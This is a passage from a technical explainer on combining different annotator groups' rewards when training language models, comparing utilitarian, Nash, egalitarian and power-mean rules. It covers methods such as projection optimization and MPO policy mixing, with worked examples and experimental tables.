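The policy can then train on R_α like an ordinary reward. The score is the weighted sum at α = 0 and moves towards the lowest reward as α falls or the highest as α rises. With 80/20 weights, A scores 0.80 and B 0.62 at α = 0. A still leads by 0.70 to 0.62 at α = −1, but B overtakes it once α drops below about −1.75.

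The choice stays the same if everyone's rewards shift together, but comparisons leave a separate constant open for each type. If we add c to type 2's rewards, its term becomes

w_2 exp(α(r_2(y) + c)) = (w_2 e^(αc)) · exp(α r_2(y)).

The shift therefore changes type 2's effective weight. In the running example, the rule with α = −2 chooses B. Adding 1 to type 2's rewards is equivalent to cutting its weight from 20% to 3%, and the rule then chooses A. Subtracting 2 instead is equivalent to raising the weight to 93%, and the rule then chooses C. The unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the effective weights can too, without anyone choosing them.

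Normalizing each type's rewards first solves this. With the log-partition shift described earlier, type k's reward becomes β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_k is the policy trained for type k alone. If we put this into R_α and add the KL penalty, the reference policy cancels and the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ (Σ w_k π_k(y)^a)^(1/a), with a = αβ.

This is a power mean of the types' own policies. At a = 0 it is the geometric mean, which is the utilitarian policy, and at a = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, which is the lottery over types. As a falls towards minus infinity, each response's probability becomes proportional to the lowest probability that any type's own policy gives it. With equal weights, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the probability of B is 3% at a = 1, 69% at a = 0 and 99.5% in the limit. The lottery neglects B because it corresponds to a positive α, here 10, which favors responses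 that one type loves over responses that both types like.

Park and colleagues reach a similar result by using a power mean to pool the probabilities that annotators report. They show that this pooling is equivalent to their reward formula under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

### Reweighting the types at each step

A rule that averages first cannot turn into a fixed reward, because a type's influence depends on how well the whole policy currently serves it. But near any given policy it behaves like a weighted sum. For a power mean, the weight of type k in that sum is proportional to

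w_k · V_k^(p−1).

At p = 1, the weight on each type is its fixed type weight, and at p = 0 it is the Nash weight w_k/V_k. As p falls, the weight concentrates on the type with the lowest value, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

The training loop is the same as in MaxMin-RLHF, except that the estimated averages set a weight for every type instead of selecting only the type with the lowest average. The next policy update then uses the weighted sum of the type rewards as its reward.

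This takes only a little more compute than ordinary training, since only the number of reward scores per answer goes up. But each new rule or set of weights needs a new training run. The estimates of each type's average reward also need smoothing. At the Nash optimum of the running example, type 2's reward is 0.7 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.35. An average over 64 answers is typically off by about 0.04, which changes type 2's weight by about 13%. A running average over many batches reduces this error, but reacts more slowly when the policy changes.

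### The projection method

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, replace the nonlinear problem with a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target level c and defines the target set as all lists of values whose power mean is at least c. Training then looks for the policy whose values, minus the KL penalty, lie closest to that set. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weighted sum of rewards.
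2. Estimate its value to each type and average this with the results of earlier rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to that average.
4. Use the remaining gaps between the average and that point as the next weights.

Suppose the target in the running example is at least 0.65 for both types, and ignore the KL penalty. Equal weights give B, with values of 0.60 and 0.70. Only type 1 falls short, so it gets all the weight in the second round, which gives A. The average over the two rounds is (0.80, 0.35). Now only type 2 falls short, so it gets all the weight in the third round, which gives C. The average over the three rounds is (0.53, 0.57), so both types fall short, and weights of 58% and 42% give B again. With more rounds these swings shrink, and the average approaches (0.634, 0.641).

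The true max-min policy gives both types 0.636. The method's result differs slightly because the target of 0.65 is out of reach, so the method minimizes the distance to it instead of maximizing the lowest value. With the highest attainable target, the two policies would be the same. If the developer sets the target too low, improving the policy further doesn't reduce the distance once the policy reaches the set. Xiong and Singh prove that the excess distance in the theoretical version of their method shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds and of the number of comparisons for each reward, if the comparisons cover the possible responses well enough.

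A full training run in every round would take a lot of compute. The practical version starts from one trained policy for each reward and uses the geometric-mean formula to optimize each weighted sum without further training. The experiments ran seven rounds and estimated the values from 100 samples in each. Changing p or the target requires only new rounds of sampling.

The method can also serve groups that value the same qualities differently, such as one that cares mostly about safety and another that cares mostly about humor. Each group gets its own target set. The developer can aim for the overlap of all the sets, or minimize a weighted combination of the distances to them. Xiong and Singh estimate how much a group cares about each quality from how often its members say that two answers differ most on that quality. These estimates measure a group's priorities among qualities, but they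 don't determine how much each group's interests should count relative to those of other groups.

### Mixing policies that already exist

*MPO* also starts from one trained policy per type, and handles two rules. If the developer has fixed the type weights, the weighted geometric mean is the answer and nothing remains to compute. For max-min, Wang, Gui and colleagues look for the weights λ_k that minimize

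E_x[log Σ_y Π π_k(y|x)^(λ_k)].

The search starts with equal weights. Each step draws a prompt, samples several responses from the reference policy, and estimates how the expression would change with each weight. The search then multiplies the weights by factors that favor the types whose own policies give the mixture's responses the least probability relative to the reference policy. The derivation divides each product of probabilities by the reference policy's probability, but the printed pseudocode omits this division, so a developer should follow the derivation.

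In the running example with β = 0.1, the search would lead to almost the same weights and policy as full max-min training.

Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the method on the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, with policies for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference model's. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three qualities. Reward Soups, an older method, averages the trained models with equal weights.

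| KL coefficient | MPO | MaxMin-RLHF | Reward Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 53.1% | 46.1% | 50.0% |

With the lighter penalty, all three methods did worse than the untrained reference model on their weakest quality, so MPO's small lead there means little. Its lead with the heavier penalty is more convincing. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is still confounded by a difference in training, because that method used ready-made reward models while MPO's policies learned directly from the preference data. At β = 0.1, the humorous policy got almost no weight because the harmless policy was already humorous enough.

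Mixing saves training, but each answer takes more memory and computation because all the policies have to be loaded and run together. Mixing is also usually approximate. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the next-token probabilities and rescaling them at each step gives a slightly different policy, because the rescaling depends on what the model has written so far.

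| Method | What it needs | Cost of trying another rule | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward for each response | Type reward models | New training run | Combine first |
| Reweighting at each step | Type reward models | New training run | Average first |
| Projection, practical version | A policy and a reward model per type | A few rounds of sampling | Average first |
| MPO | A policy per type | A search over weights, for max-min or a weighted sum only | Average first |

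### Comparing rules on the same rewards

Few experiments change the welfare function and hold everything else fixed. Bakker and colleagues ran the earliest one for language models in 2022. Their model drafted 16 consensus statements for a group of participants. They then used the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules to select one statement each, based on the same predictions of how much each participant would agree. The participants rated the selected statements. If the rules worked as intended, each rule's selection should have scored highest on that rule's own measure.

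No rule's picks scored clearly higher than another's on the welfare measure that rule was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, with the utilitarian picks scoring higher on egalitarian welfare than the egalitarian picks. Bakker and colleagues suggest that utilitarian selection already helps the least satisfied participant, which makes the rules hard to tell apart. The difference could also be due to chance. Three pairs of rules and three measures make nine comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would look significant about 37% of the time even with no real differences.

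The reward model's training may also have put the egalitarian rule at a disadvantage. The model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same participant, so each participant's predicted scores include an arbitrary constant. These constants can change which statement the egalitarian rule chooses, but not which one the utilitarian rule chooses. The egalitarian rule may therefore have chosen statements to suit participants who only appeared to disagree.

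The rules' results differed more clearly in *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024), a study of a health program in India. It used data from a nonprofit that sends weekly voice messages to mothers, and whose health workers can phone only some of them. Each simulation covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. Choosing whom to call is a restless bandit problem, in which a planner allocates a limited resource among many people whose situations keep changing. A language model wrote 20 candidate reward functions for the planner in response to requests such as giving priority to both older and low-income mothers. A simulator scored each candidate for the two groups, and a welfare function picked one.

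Across 180 combinations of requests and simulations, the utilitarian and egalitarian picks differed a lot in the two groups' total improvement but much less in the smaller of the two improvements. In individual cases the two rules often chose very different candidates, and the egalitarian picks were more balanced. The Nash picks resembled the utilitarian ones but did slightly worse on every relevant measure. All three rules make the trade-off explicit, and all three beat the earlier method of letting the language model choose, on both the total and the smaller improvement. The two groups are closer to annotator types than helpfulness and harmlessness are, although the effects of the phone calls were partly synthetic.

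Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on the welfare lost to noisy scores. If every score is within a factor of 0.9 of its true value in either direction, choosing the policy that maximizes any power mean of the scores loses at most 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the best available welfare. The result requires positive scores and proportional errors, so it doesn't cover scores shifted by an unknown constant.

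The most direct recent comparison for language models comes from Xiong and Singh, who fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with p = 0.5, halfway between the utilitarian and Nash rules. One baseline mixes the same policies according to a plain weighted sum. Another combines the rewards for each response and trains on the result. The table shows the distance from the target set, where lower is better. The first weight in each row is for harmlessness.

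| Weights | Harmless and helpful: projection | Weighted sum | Combined per response | Harmless and humorous: projection | Weighted sum | Combined per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.555 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 1.767 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 1.459 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 2.011 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 1.314 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 1.970 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 1.004 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 2.411 |
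| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.526 | 0.217 | 0.396 | 2.068 |

For harmlessness and helpfulness, changing the rule made a large difference with lopsided weights but little at 0.3 and 0.7. For harmlessness and humor, it made almost no difference in three of the five rows. The measure favors the projection method, which is designed to minimize this distance. The poor results for the combined reward are weak evidence against combining first, because the rewards were often negative. Fractional powers of negative numbers are undefined, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero, which left training with no signal to improve them.

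### When the rules agree

The rules agree when one response suits everyone well enough. Suppose that B gives both types a reward of b instead of 0.6 and 0.7. The egalitarian rule always chooses B once b reaches 0.5. With 80/20 weights, the utilitarian rule and the Nash rule with zero points of 0 do so once b reaches 0.8, so above 0.8 all three rules produce the same policy.

The choice of rule also matters little when each policy is about equally valuable to all types. If the values to different types differ by at most ε under every policy, then two rules' scores for the same policy also differ by at most ε, because every power mean lies between the lowest and highest value. Replacing one rule's best policy with another's therefore lowers the first rule's score by at most 2ε.

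The number of candidate responses has little effect on how often the utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree. Suppose two equally weighted types have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two rules pick the same response from a list of two in five cases out of six (83%), and from a very long list in about 79% (π/4). It matters more whether the list contains responses that help one type at the other's expense. Bakker and colleagues may have found a null result partly because their sixteen drafts, which one model wrote from the same set of opinions, were all compromises.

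A heavy KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps every policy close to the same starting point. The next table gives the value to type 2 in the running example, with 80/20 weights for the utilitarian rule and a uniform reference policy.

| KL coefficient | Utilitarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Experiments that train gently may therefore find small differences between rules that would be large under stronger optimization.

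The rules produce different policies when annotator types want opposite things, no good compromise exists, and one type is much larger or has more widely spread rewards. Even then, the type weights can matter more than the rule. Without a KL penalty, the size-weighted utilitarian policy gives the two types rewards of 1 and 0. Switching to equal weights changes these to 0.60 and 0.70, and then switching to the egalitarian rule changes them only to 0.64 and 0.64. A developer's decision to set the weights by the number of annotators may therefore affect the policy more than the choice of welfare function does.

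### A few policies that cover many rules

Instead of choosing p in advance, a developer can prepare a small set of policies and compare what they do. Kim, Moondra and colleagues construct sets that contain, for every p from minus infinity to 1, a policy whose welfare is at least a fraction α of the best possible. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the exponential rule.)

Their algorithm starts at a p low enough that the best policy for it also reaches a fraction α of the optimum under the egalitarian rule. With two equally weighted types and α = 0.9, this p is about −6.6. The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which the current policy still reaches a fraction α of the optimum, adds the best policy for that p, and repeats until p reaches 1. A power mean never falls as p rises, so checking the ends of an interval covers every p in between. The number of policies grows at most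 in proportion to log κ / log(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest.

They tested this in three settings: aid to 12 groups of neighborhoods after a disaster, a taxi that serves four routes, and the same Indian health program that Verma and colleagues studied. The table shows the fraction of the best welfare that each set reached at the p where it did worst.

| Policies in the set | Disaster aid | Health program | Taxi |
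|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Three policies were nearly enough for the whole family in each setting. The taxi results don't improve steadily as the set grows, and a set of eight reached only 0.87. Kim, Moondra and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima. A heuristic that uses fewer optimizations covers both ends of the range first, then repeatedly splits the interval with the worst coverage. For disaster aid, its set of five policies reached 0.92 with 5 optimizations, while the full algorithm needed 62 to reach 1.00.

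In the running example with equal weights, always answering B achieves at least 94% of the best welfare for every p. With 80/20 weights, a policy that answers A 25% of the time and B 75% achieves at least 83%. But these percentages, like any calculated from welfare scores, depend on the zero point. For example, with 80/20 weights, adding 10 to every reward raises B from 78% to 98% of the best utilitarian welfare, so a developer who relies on such a guarantee has to justify the zero point.

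Groups can also fare very differently even when coverage is high. In the health program, one policy came within 8% of the optimum for every p, yet Verma and colleagues found that the rules often favored different groups of mothers in individual cases. The value each type receives under each policy is therefore more informative than the welfare score alone.

In these tests, each optimization only had to search a fixed collection of trained policies. For a language model, each optimization could require a full training run, unless the developer generates candidate policies with a mixing method such as projection. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, present sets of candidate policies as a way for decision-makers to explore trade-offs without committing to one definition of welfare in advance. They also describe work on learning the aggregation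 rule from past decisions, which would show which rule an organization has been following, even if no one there chose it.
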